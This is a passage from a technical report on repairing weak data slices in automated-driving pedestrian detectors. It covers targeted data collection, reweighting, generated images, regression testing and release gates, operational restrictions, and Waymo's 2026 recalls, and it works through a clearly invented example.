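Developers therefore have to stop dividing at some point. A separate limit makes sense for a subgroup if the hazard differs, if a different remedy might be necessary, or if fairness demands it. Children meet the fairness condition, and probably also the hazard condition because they may run into the road unexpectedly. Pedestrians with red scarves meet none of the conditions unless tests suggest that scarves matter. For groups without their own limit, the team can still record the misses and investigate if they accumulate.

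When a group needs a limit but has too few cases, the developers should collect more data, from staged scenes if necessary. Until then, they should report the upper bound on the miss rate. If they have found only 20 children at 40–60 m at night and the detector missed none, its miss rate for such children could still be as high as 14%.

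## Does collecting data for a weak slice repair it?

In the invented example, the detector misses 24% of pedestrians 40–60 m away at night, and the new requirement allows 5%. The training set contains few such pedestrians, so the developers collect 5,000 more images of them and retrain the network. The miss rate falls to 11%, a large improvement but still more than twice the limit.

Published repair experiments also tend to improve the model. But most measure the improvement over all inputs, so they don't show whether the weak slice itself got better.

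### The collection loop

Targeted data collection has five steps:

1. Describe the slice in terms that somebody can search for or record. For the invented detector, the dataset requirements already contain such a description.
2. Find matching images, either in existing recordings or by sending out cars. HiBug2 tags every image in a pool and first takes those that match the slices with the worst performance. Chen and colleagues needed about 6 seconds per query, so tagging a million images with 50 queries in parallel would take about 33 hours.
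3. Label the images.
4. Retrain the network, usually on the old and new data together. Training on the new images alone is quicker but more likely to harm other slices.
5. Test the network on held-out examples of the slice.

The developers then repeat the loop with whatever weaknesses remain. Abbaspour and colleagues call this a data flywheel. AIDE (Liang and colleagues, 2024) automated much of this loop for object detectors. According to *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), AIDE links the discovery of new object categories to image retrieval, automatic labelling and detector updates. Finding new categories is a somewhat different problem from detecting a known category in bad light, where the detector already has a label for the objects it misses.

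The test in step 5 is unreliable if the training and test data come from the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two datasets for learning road maps in which the same places appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers split the data by location, performance dropped significantly.

The developers in the invented example therefore use two test sets, both from streets that are not in the training data. They compare versions of the network on a development set of 400 different people, and they don't use the 208-person set from the requirement until they think a version will pass.

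### Targeted images against random ones

A retrained network can improve for reasons unrelated to the slice, such as more training or more data of any kind. A control shows how much of the improvement comes from these other reasons. In the invented example, the developers train a second copy with 5,000 randomly chosen images from ordinary drives, and it misses 21% of the far pedestrians at night. So about 3 of the 13 percentage points of improvement would have come from any new data.

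Chen and colleagues used such a control in three tasks. They compared HiBug2 with random selection and with HiBug, an earlier version of the tool, and averaged each result over five runs:

| Task | Images added | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling five kinds of bear apart (accuracy) | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Locating people's joints (average precision) | About 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
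| Detecting cars and pedestrians (mean average precision) | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

Random images account for 63% of the improvement in the bear task, 41% in the joint task and only 13% in the street images. The street result is the most relevant here and the most encouraging. The detector had already trained on 1,000 images from the same collection, and another 500 random ones hardly helped.

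The bear result is weaker than it looks because the test set has only 250 images, so the difference between 0.839 and 0.817 is five or six images. Averaging over five runs reduces the random variation from training, but not from the choice of test images.

These are all overall scores on held-out data, so they don't show that the weak slices were repaired. HiBug2 selects street images by the detector's average performance on slices that match the objects in them, so it probably picks images that are hard in several ways. Training on hard images could help with many objects outside the worst slices. A second control, with images chosen only because the detector did badly on them, would show whether the slices themselves matter.

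Chen and colleagues did follow one slice separately, training the bear classifier on 20 more images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.875 on that slice and from 0.840 to 0.862 on overlapping slices, but fell on unrelated ones. They measured this on the same data in which they had found the slice, so selection bias may account for part of the gain. The slice may also have been small, as its accuracies would fit a slice of only 16 images, with 8 correct before and 14 after.

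### What an average can hide

Yu and colleagues report results for weak groups as well as averages. One of their classifiers predicts whether the person in a celebrity portrait has blond hair, and their search found that it often failed on blond men. To simulate data collection, they added the validation set's images of blond men to the training set. For people without blond hair, the weak slice was women in vintage-style portraits. The dataset has no label for such portraits, so they added the images in the slice itself.

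They did the same with a classifier that predicts from chest X-rays whether a patient is ill. Its weak slices were frontal views of ill patients and left lateral views of healthy ones. In both cases, they gave the control the same number of random images and retrained each model three times.

| | Before | Random images | Guided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, average accuracy | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
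| Portraits, worst group | 37.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% |
| Chest X-rays, average accuracy | 86.7% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 40.3% | 50.0% | 70.1% |

For the portraits, targeting improved results in the worst group by 17 percentage points more than random images did, but the averages showed no benefit from it. The spread between training runs was about 3 points or less, so random variation in training does not explain the difference in the worst group.

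However, the experiment was easier than real data collection. The images of blond men already had correct labels and came from the same source as the rest of the dataset, whereas a carmaker has to find its far pedestrians in unlabelled recordings. The groups in the table come from a benchmark that divides the data by annotated attributes, and for the X-rays they may not match the slices. Even after the repair, the portrait classifier misclassified 40% of the worst group.

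### Giving old images more weight

A team can also give errors on a weak slice more weight during training, which requires no new data. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bicycles partly hidden by a person. They fine-tuned a Faster R-CNN detector on the 3,252 COCO training images that contain bicycles. For the repair, they grouped the training errors by object class and by whether the image probably contained a partly hidden bicycle. Every group started with the same weight, so at first a rare group counted as much as a common one.

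The detector's mean average precision for bicycles was 27.2 before the repair. Ordinary further training raised it to 28.6, and training with weights raised it to 33.6. The share of bicycles that the detector found, averaged over several settings, rose from 39.3% to 41.1% with ordinary further training and to 47.1% with weights.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the slice. The scores cover all bicycles, with no separate result for the half-hidden ones. The learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes the network, was also five times higher in the version with weights than in the other. The larger steps alone might explain some of the gain, and a run with the higher rate and no weights would have shown whether they did.

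Their method is also supposed to increase the weight of groups with high errors as training proceeds, but at the settings they report, this had very little effect. Even if the losses of two groups had differed by 1 throughout the roughly 2,000 steps, their weights would have ended only about 2% apart. Any benefit of the weights must therefore have come mostly from starting the groups with equal weights.

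Reweighting takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it first, but it can't add anything that the old images lack. If the developers in the invented example gave their 1,000 images of far pedestrians at night six times the weight, those images would count as much as 6,000 but still show the same people on the same roads, and the network might simply memorise them.

### Generated images

Image generators can supply examples that are rare or would be dangerous to record. *SafeFix* (2025) uses an image generator for slices that make up only a small share of the training data. It generates images with the slice's attributes, filters out unsuitable ones with a vision-language model, and retrains the original model on the rest. Restricting the method to rare slices is sensible, because rarity is the one cause of weak performance that more images should remove.

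Yao and colleagues built a similar loop for a detector that uses six cameras on a car. In each round, they selected the 75 validation scenes where the detector did worst and noted up to four weak object classes in each. An agent built on a GPT-6 model looked at these scenes and edited similar ones from the training set, inserting objects or changing the weather. A video generator then produced labelled videos from the edited scenes.

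The detector's mean average precision reached 45.98 (out of 100), 4.09 points higher than with generated videos that replayed the dataset without targeting, and it took about half as many generated frames. This supports targeting more directly than a comparison with a detector trained without generated data.

But Yao and colleagues used the same 150 validation scenes to choose the targets and measure the result. The agent also kept notes on which edits had raised the validation scores and used those notes in later rounds. No validation image went into training, but the loop still adapted to those scenes, so the gain could be smaller on scenes it never used.

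*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) studies systems in which vehicles share what their sensors detect, and it reports errors separately by condition. After retraining on generated scenes, errors on hidden objects fell by 54.9% on average, and errors on distant objects by 30.2%. Overall precision also improved on the original test scenes, so the systems had not merely learned features specific to the generated scenes.

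The reductions are measured against the same systems before retraining, so they include any improvement that additional training of any kind would have produced. A relative reduction can also leave many errors. If the invented detector's misses fell by 30.2%, its miss rate would drop from 24% to about 17%.

### Which experiments bear on safety?

To show that targeted data repairs a weakness in a car, an experiment needs a control with untargeted data, a separate score for the weak slice on data not used to find it, and a task in which errors can hurt people.

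| Experiment | Control with untargeted data | Separate score for the weakness | Safety-relevant task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, street images | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, teddy bears | No | Yes, but on the data used in the search | No |
| Yu and colleagues, portraits | Yes | Yes, for the worst group | No |
| Yu and colleagues, chest X-rays | Yes | For groups that may differ from the slices | Yes |
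| Zhang and colleagues, bicycles | Yes, but with a lower learning rate | No | Partly |
| Yao and colleagues, driving scenes | Yes, also generated | By object class, on the scenes that chose the targets | Yes |
| *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* | Comparison with the systems before retraining | Yes, for hidden and distant objects | Yes |

None of the driving experiments meets all three conditions, but the controlled comparisons consistently favour targeting across quite different tasks and kinds of data. It is therefore reasonable to expect targeting to help. Each team has to measure for itself how much it helps a particular slice.

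### Why the new data may not help

If new data doesn't repair a weak slice, the first thing to suspect is that the developers misidentified the cause. In the invented example, developers who still blamed dark clothing might have ordered 5,000 staged photographs of people in dark coats. If only 500 of these showed somebody 40–60 m away, the number of useful training images would have risen from 1,000 to 1,500, and the miss rate might have fallen only to about 20%.

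Sometimes the images don't contain enough information for any network. A pedestrian's height in the image is roughly

height in pixels = image width in pixels / (2 × tan(half the viewing angle)) × real height / distance

Yao and colleagues used 448 pixels as one of the image widths for their detector. With a 70° viewing angle, a person 1.7 m tall and 50 m away would be about 11 pixels high in such an image, compared with about 47 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Collecting more images at 448 pixels would not restore the missing detail, but increasing the input size could. Darkness causes a similar problem, because a coat exactly as dark as the hedge behind it has no visible outline for the detector to learn.

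Developers can check for such a limit by showing people the images in which the detector missed a pedestrian, mixed with empty scenes, and asking them to mark any pedestrians. If people can't find the missed pedestrians either, more data probably won't help much, although networks can occasionally use contrasts that people overlook on a screen.

Poor labels can make the new data useless or even harmful. If an annotator overlooks a faint pedestrian at 55 m, training treats the unlabelled pedestrian as background. Automatic labelling carries the same risk because the labelling model may be weak in the same conditions as the detector. Abbaspour and colleagues note that such models make unpredictable errors, which slows human review. To label distant pedestrians at night, annotators can use lidar, or find the person in a later frame, when the car is closer, and trace them back to the earlier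 frames.

The collected images can also be less varied than real examples of the condition on the road. At nine frames per person, the 5,000 images could show as few as 560 people, perhaps on only a few streets. The developers should therefore limit the number of frames per person and per street.

A search also can't find conditions that nobody has recorded. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) used a score for risky conditions to select 200 driving frames for an audit from a pool of 1,000. Small pedestrians appeared in 83% of the selected frames, compared with 23.5% of a random selection. But only 1% of the selected frames were taken at night, and none had glare. The pool contained only two night frames and three with glare, so even a perfect search would have found few. To get more data on such conditions, developers have to record new drives, stage scenes or generate images.

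### How many images would be enough?

The first images of a neglected condition usually help the most. *AdaptAV* (2026) retrained a detector on successive parts of a large driving dataset. A single pass through the data improved the detector greatly, while redundant frames added little information.

A learning curve relates a model's error to the amount of training data. *Slice Tuner* (2020) estimates a curve for each slice and uses them to divide a limited data collection budget. A slice whose curve is still steep gets more new data than one whose curve is almost flat, though the allocation also accounts for fairness between slices. Because early estimates are unreliable, the tool updates the curves as new data arrives. In the paper's experiments, Slice Tuner gave better accuracy and fairness than the alternatives for the same budget, even when the curves were unreliable.

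A common form for such a curve is

miss rate = floor + a × (number of matching training images)^(−b)

The floor is the part that no amount of this kind of data removes, and b determines how fast the rest shrinks. With b = 0.44, each doubling of the data removes about 26% of what remains above the floor.

The invented developers had 1,000 matching images at the start. They retrained the network with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 new ones and tested each version on the 400 people in the development set. Two quite different curves fit the results:

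| Matching training images | Measured miss rate | Curve without a floor | Curve with a floor of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 17% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| 3,000 | 14.5% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| 6,000 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 12,000 | – | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| 37,000 | – | 5.0% | 7.9% |

The developers need another 31,000 images to reach 5% if the first curve is right, and will never reach it if the second is. The measurements can't distinguish the two curves, because each measurement has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 percentage points, while the curves differ by at most 1 point up to 6,000 images. Even at 12,000 images, the developers would need more than 2,000 different test people to tell the curves apart.

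The detector needs a true miss rate of about 2% to have a good chance of passing the 208-person test. Even the optimistic curve, which has no floor, reaches that rate only at about 300,000 images. It is unwise to trust the curve so far beyond the data, but it does show that a second order of 5,000 images won't be enough.

Dividing the development set turns out to be more useful than extending the curve. Half of the 400 people stood on lit streets and half on unlit roads, and the 5,000 new images were divided in the same way:

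| | Misses before | Misses after 5,000 new images |
|---|---|---|
| Lit streets | 40 of 200 (20%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Unlit roads | 56 of 200 (28%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

On lit streets, the main problem was probably a lack of training data, and the new images mostly fixed it. The 4% is still too uncertain to prove that the detector meets the limit there. On unlit roads, the same number of new images helped much less, which suggests that the camera often receives too little light. The developers can check this by driving towards the same people with low beams and then with high beams. If the detector finds them only with high beams, the money for the next 30,000 images would be better spent on headlamps or another sensor.

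## What gets worse when a model is retrained to fix a weakness?

The 5,000 new images made the invented detector much better at finding distant pedestrians at night. On the original 20,000 test pedestrians, its misses fell from 1,200 to 1,100, so its average performance improved too. But on another test set, of 1,000 different children at dusk, its misses rose from 40 to 70.

A slice regression is a rise in errors on one slice after an update. It can happen because the network uses the same weights for all inputs. Training that makes the network respond to faint figures 50 m away also changes its response to every other image.

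Retraining also changes the proportions of the training data. If the old training set had 50,000 images, the share showing distant pedestrians at night rose from 2% to 11%, and the share showing children at dusk fell slightly. If the developers had continued training on the new images alone, the update would have included almost no images of children at dusk.

Random variation between training runs, or a change in the cues the network relies on, can also make the network fail on cases it used to handle correctly.

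### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls a test case a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new model gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in the error rate is the share of negative flips minus the share of positive flips, so the error rate can fall even when the new model makes many new errors.

In one experiment, two image classifiers with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy. They disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the test images without improving accuracy.

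Adding data did not prevent negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues trained a model on half of the images in each class, then continued training it on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 24.9%, but 3.3% of the test images were negative flips. The update must have corrected about 7% of the test images, so it fixed roughly two old errors for each new one it introduced.

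### Testing the same children twice

Both versions of the invented detector ran on the same 1,000 children, so the developers can compare the results child by child:

| | New network finds | New network misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old network finds | 915 | 45 |
| Old network misses | 15 | 25 |

McNemar's test uses only the 60 children on whom the networks differ. If the update had made no overall difference, each of these children would be equally likely to be a new miss or a corrected one.

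statistic = (new misses − corrected misses)² / (new misses + corrected misses) = (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and a value of 15 or more about 0.01% of the time, so the retrained network is clearly worse for children at dusk.

Comparing only the two miss rates ignores how many misses the update corrected and how many it caused. Suppose the new network had missed 55 children instead of 70. A test that treated the old network's 40 misses and these 55 as results from two separate groups would find nothing unusual, because chance would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. But if the update had corrected 3 misses and caused 18, McNemar's statistic would be 10.7, and chance would produce a value that high only about 0.1% of the time. If it had instead corrected 30 and caused 45, the miss rates would be the same but the statistic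 would be 3, which is unremarkable.

An update can cause new errors even when the statistic is zero. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example of two updates with the same net effect on ten cases, although one breaks a single case and the other breaks three. If the detector's update had corrected 35 misses and caused 35 others, the developers should still look at the new misses, because they might share a property and form a new slice.

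Repeated frames of the same child would also weaken this evidence. If the 1,000 images showed only 200 children in five frames each, and each child's frames always flipped together, the statistic would be 3 instead of 15.

The developers should also compare the networks at the same rate of false alarms. A detector reports a box only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and retraining can lower confidence scores overall. If it has, lowering the threshold might let the retrained network detect many of the children it now misses.

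### One shortcut replaced by another

A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when developers remove only one of two shortcuts. They built a dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding another object beside each car. The model had to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, 95% of the cars had a matching background, such as an alley for a city car, and 95% had a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a city car.

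The table shows results for group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high errors. It needs labels that identify the groups. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue does not match the car.

| Shortcut labels used | Accuracy on the usual mix | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
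| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), training a model against one shortcut made it more dependent on the other. Training with labels for both shortcuts reduced all three drops in accuracy, but accuracy on the usual mix of images fell by 6 points. The appendix gives a test set of 500 images, so each combination of cues has only about 125, but all four methods that used labels for one shortcut increased dependence on the other, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

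Some of their results on ordinary photographs are weaker. Many training images of cardboard boxes carried a watermark, and models used it to recognise boxes. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on boxes by 30 points, and by 36 points when the researchers altered textures in the training images. With the dataset's usual 50 test images per class, the six-point difference is three images.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) attributes the trade-off to the loss of a cue that happened to help on some images. Suppose a bird's shape adds 3 points towards the right answer, while the background and a watermark each add or subtract 2. When only the watermark is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. If retraining removes the influence of the background, that total falls to 1, so the model may now misclassify a blurred bird. When both cues are misleading, retraining raises the total from −1 to 1, so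 the worst group improves.

Alavi found this pattern in photographs of birds with artificial backgrounds and watermarks. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy for birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The edits were exact because the images were composites, and developers can't expect such exact edits with real street scenes.

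In the invented example, the old network may have relied partly on colour. Images from unlit roads contain little colour, so training on them would make the network rely on it less. Detection could then improve at night but get worse at dusk, if bright jackets had helped the old network detect children despite their small size. The developers could check this by comparing how many children in bright and in grey clothing the old and retrained networks miss.

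### Regressions in recent driving models

Recent experiments with planners and vision-language models show how large regressions can be in driving software, although they do not test pedestrian detectors. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two planners, which choose the car's path from a map and a list of surrounding objects. They trained each planner on seven groups of driving scenarios, one after another, then tested it in simulation on 56 scenes of 20 seconds each.

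The first planner originally passed 32 scenes. After updates to all its weights, it failed 19 of those and passed 4 that it had previously failed. The second planner originally passed 48 scenes. After updates through adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a fixed network, it failed 28 of those and passed 2 that it had previously failed. When stored examples from earlier groups were mixed into each update, it failed only 1 of the 48 and again passed 2 that it had previously failed.

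Fifty-six scenes are too few to establish the complete repair that the last result suggests. On 630 scenes, the planner trained with stored examples scored 0.820, compared with 0.851 for the original. None of the 24 update runs in the main experiment measurably improved on the original planner in simulation.

Training on all seven groups together avoided much of the damage. The second planner scored 0.823 before any update. With adapters, it scored 0.822 after training on all the groups together and 0.318 after learning them in sequence. This supports retraining on old and new data together, as the developers in the invented example did. Li, Mao and colleagues used a fixed training recipe and always kept the last version of the model, so a team that tuned its training might lose less.

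Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also lose abilities when developers adapt them to driving. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a driving model that overlooked kerbs and rocks its general-purpose predecessor had recognised. Retraining all the weights caused severe forgetting when test scenes differed from the training data. Retraining only a small set of added weights caused less forgetting, but the model did worse on the driving tasks. A language model graded the written answers, which don't show whether a model that recognises a rock would steer around it.

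### Preventing regressions during training

A team can train the new model to imitate the old one, a method called distillation, but ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore used focal distillation, which penalises differences from the old model's outputs six times as heavily where the old model was right. They tested it by training the same classifier design twice on the same data. The old model's error rate was 30.2%, or 26.1% for the ensemble.

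| Method | New error rate | Negative flips | Size of new model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 12 million |
| Ensemble of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% | 187 million |

Simply giving extra weight to the old model's successes is unreliable. On a second dataset, it raised negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1%.

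Focal distillation kept the model small, but it can limit how much the new model improves. When the new model had twice as much data as the old one, distillation reduced negative flips from 4.0% to 2.9% but lost about a quarter of the accuracy gain. For the invented detector, imitating the old network on distant pedestrians at night would work against the purpose of the update, so the developers could leave those images out of the distillation.

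An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which cancels some of their individual errors. A car would have to run all the networks in the time now available for one. Yan and colleagues consider ensembles impractical for large systems.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions two other approaches. One trains the new model under a limit on the rate of negative flips. The other keeps the old model running alongside the new one and either chooses between their outputs or combines them. If the invented car accepted pedestrian detections from either network, it would miss only the 25 children whom both networks miss. But it would have to run both networks and would react to false alarms from either.

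Repeated training runs help developers find out whether the new images caused the regression. McNemar's test shows only that two particular networks differ. The developers could train five copies on the old data and five on the new data, with different random seeds. If the copies trained on the old data missed between 35 and 75 children, ordinary variation between training runs could explain the 70 misses. The developers could then release a better copy, but they would have to test it on new children, because the best of five results is partly luck.

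### Regression suites and release gates

A regression suite combines the regression tests for all slices confirmed so far, so the suite in the invented example would now include tests for distant pedestrians at night and for children at dusk.

Developers can't reliably predict which cases will break, so keeping only the likely ones would save work but could miss some. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from other cases. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the usefulness of signals for predicting regressions depended mainly on the task.

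A test suite also becomes less informative with reuse. If developers repeatedly choose the version with the best results on the same images, they will gradually select networks that suit those images. They should replace some of the images regularly and reserve a separate set for the release decision. Including groups that the updates do not target also helps, since these can reveal side effects.

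A release gate is a rule that blocks an update if it fails a test. The test has to use a measure that reflects what the car does. Li, Mao and colleagues found that a gate based on the distance between planned and recorded paths would have approved 6 of 12 updated versions of the first planner, even though all six drove worse than the original in simulation. An updated pedestrian detector could also miss fewer people per frame but first detect them later, so a gate should also check the distance at first detection.

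### Too many gates

Suppose the suite has 50 slices, and each gate has a 5% chance of failing when its slice has not become worse. If the results are independent, a harmless update has a 92% chance of failing at least one gate. A rule that forbids any rise in a measured miss rate would reject harmless updates even more often. With 20 unchanged slices, the chance that none appears worse is roughly one in a million.

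A Bonferroni correction would lower the false-alarm rate of each gate to 0.1%, but more real regressions would then pass. If the networks differ on 60 children, a gate at the 5% level fails the update if at least 37 of them are new misses, whereas a gate at the 0.1% level fails it only if at least 43 are.

A second test on fresh data is a better way to handle most false alarms. If a slice is flagged only when it fails both tests at the 5% level, the chance that a harmless update gets at least one of the 50 slices flagged drops to about 12%. The developers need new images only for the slices that failed the first test. For the most dangerous slices, they could block the release until the second result is available.

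A slice can pass such a gate and still be less safe than before, because a small test can easily fail to detect a regression. For important slices, the developers should require evidence that the miss rate has not risen by more than a stated margin. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and the networks differ on 6% of the children. Even if the true miss rate has not changed, the developers need about 3,700 children for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any increase is within the margin. If distillation limits unnecessary changes so that the networks differ on only 2%, they need about 1,200.

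### What developers have to argue again

Some evidence does not depend on the network. Traffic counts and stopping distances remain valid if the car and its ODD have not changed. The test images and their labels also remain usable, unless the developers used them to choose the new version.

The measured miss rates, the track test results and the finding that clothing made no difference at equal distance all come from the old network. The retrained network might have the same properties, but the developers have to check, and they also have to search its results for new slices.

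Even the 5% limit in the invented requirement may need rechecking, because it depends on how often the radar detects people the camera misses. The new network misses different people, and the radar may be worse at detecting them.

The developers can reduce the work by running both networks on recordings from earlier drives and asking annotators to label only the cases in which the outputs differ. In the test with the children, annotators would check 60 cases instead of 1,000. This is enough to compare the networks, but it wouldn't reveal the 25 children whom both miss. The recordings also can't show what would have happened if the car had braked at a different moment, so the developers still need simulation and track tests of the updated car.

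## When should developers retrain, restrict operation or add a runtime safeguard?

After retraining, the detector in this invented example still misses 11% of pedestrians 40–60 m away at night, though its requirement allows only 5%. It also misses more children at dusk than it did before retraining. The developers want to use it on main roads at 80 km/h. They can keep retraining, restrict how the car drives at night, or add a runtime safeguard, which is a component that detects a risky condition during operation and changes what the system does.

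Retraining only works if the network can learn the condition from images. This seems to be true on lit streets, where the miss rate fell to 4%. On unlit roads the miss rate is still 18%, possibly because the camera receives too little light.

A restriction only works if a person or system can recognise the condition before the car enters it. Night is easy to recognise, but a closed lane is harder because a map shows only reported closures. Nobody can predict when a child will run out from behind a parked van.

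A runtime safeguard can respond to conditions nobody predicted, but it has to respond early enough and work in the cases where the model fails. A safeguard that uses the same dark image as the detector may well miss the same pedestrian.

### A lower speed limit at night

With the reaction time and dry-road braking assumed earlier, the invented car can stop within 40 m at up to about 69 km/h. If the developers set a night limit of 65 km/h, the car stops in about 36 m, so it can stop in time even if the network finds a pedestrian only at 40 m instead of 60 m.

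That limit is for dry roads. If the car can slow at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 50 m to stop from 65 km/h, and it would still be moving at about 32 km/h when it hit a pedestrian first detected 40 m away. The limit on wet roads would have to be about 55 km/h.

The limit also doesn't help with misses closer than 40 m, which made up 3% of cases in the developers' tests. The car can still stop from 50 km/h, but not from 65 km/h, for somebody it first detects at 25 m.

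The benefit depends on how often the misses would have led to collisions. At the encounter rate assumed for the requirement, the car would meet 1,000 pedestrians in its path in 100 million km. The retrained network would miss 110 of them, and the radar would prevent all but 11 of the resulting collisions, which is still more than the 5 that the company's risk target allows.

The obvious cost is time. A 10 km trip takes 9.2 minutes at 65 km/h instead of 7.5 minutes at 80 km/h.

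The speed limit also creates a less obvious risk from faster traffic behind. Suppose other cars travel in the same direction at 80 km/h, spaced 250 m apart. About 60 cars an hour will then catch up with the slower car, or nearly one for each kilometre it drives, and each driver will have to brake or overtake in the dark. Over 100 million km, that is about 92 million encounters. If more than one in 8.4 million of them ended in a collision as serious as hitting a pedestrian, the limit would cause more harm than the 11 collisions it prevents. The developers would have to estimate this collision rate from crash data for slow vehicles, because tests of the detector can't measure it.

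The limit also lets the developers go back to the old network, which misses 24% of the distant pedestrians but fewer children at dusk than the new one, because misses beyond 40 m no longer matter on a dry road at 65 km/h. This gives them time to train a better version without deploying the regression.

### A thermal camera instead

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so it needs no headlights. Unlike another 30,000 ordinary images, it directly addresses the suspected lack of light.

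Suppose a thermal camera with its own network misses 15% of the 400 people in the developers' night-time development set, and the retrained detector misses 44 of the 400. If the two cameras' errors were independent, the thermal camera would miss about 7 of those 44, and the pair would miss 1.7% of the 400. Suppose it instead misses 14 of the 44, perhaps because hedges and parked cars hide people from both cameras. The pair then misses 3.5%.

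| Option (all figures invented) | Distant pedestrians missed at night | Pedestrians hit per 100 million km | Time until available | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network, 80 km/h | 24% | 24 | Now | None |
| Retrained network, 80 km/h | 11% | 11 | Now | More misses of children at dusk |
| Retrained network and thermal camera, 80 km/h | 3.5% | 3.5 | Two years | Cost, and false alarms from other warm objects |
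| Old network, 65 km/h on dry roads | 24% | None because of misses beyond 40 m | Days | Slower trips, faster traffic behind |

The thermal camera looks best on safety and speed together, but its 3.5% miss rate is not far below the limit. A system with that true miss rate would pass the 208-person test only about a quarter of the time. The camera also can't sit behind the windscreen, because ordinary glass blocks the radiation it measures. People stand out less in its images on a hot night. It does nothing for cars already on the road unless the company retrofits them, whereas a software update can add a speed limit to those cars.

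### Waymo's flooded roads

In April 2026, a restriction was also the quickest response for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. An unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its defect report to the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove on. The water swept it away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

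More training images of floods might not have helped much here, because the car had already detected the water. The insufficiency was in how it responded, so a search for error slices in the perception results would have counted this case as a success.

On the same day, Waymo tightened its weather rules and changed its cars' maps to exclude more conditions in which the cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It could reach all 3,791 affected vehicles within a day because it owns them, and it did not have to wait for new driving software.

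Such a restriction depends on forecasts and maps, so it can miss a flash flood or keep cars off roads that stay dry. Waymo temporarily suspended its San Antonio service after the incident. In early May, another of its cars blocked a street in Austin because of water that drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. FOX 7 Austin does not link that car to the recall, but the case shows how a system can block traffic when it treats passable water as impassable.

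In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), listed the final remedy as still under development and asked for an amended report describing it. Waymo's report of 6 May does not describe a final remedy either, so the restriction is the only repair for flooding in these filings.

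### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes that improved how its cars responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June, lists this restriction as the interim remedy.

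The final remedy combined new software with operational changes. The software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also added a runtime safeguard by reducing speed whenever the car detected that it might be in one. The operational changes helped keep cars out of planned zones and allowed more remote assistance if a car entered one anyway. Waymo installed the software on all its driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. At the end of July it announced that its freeway service would return, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

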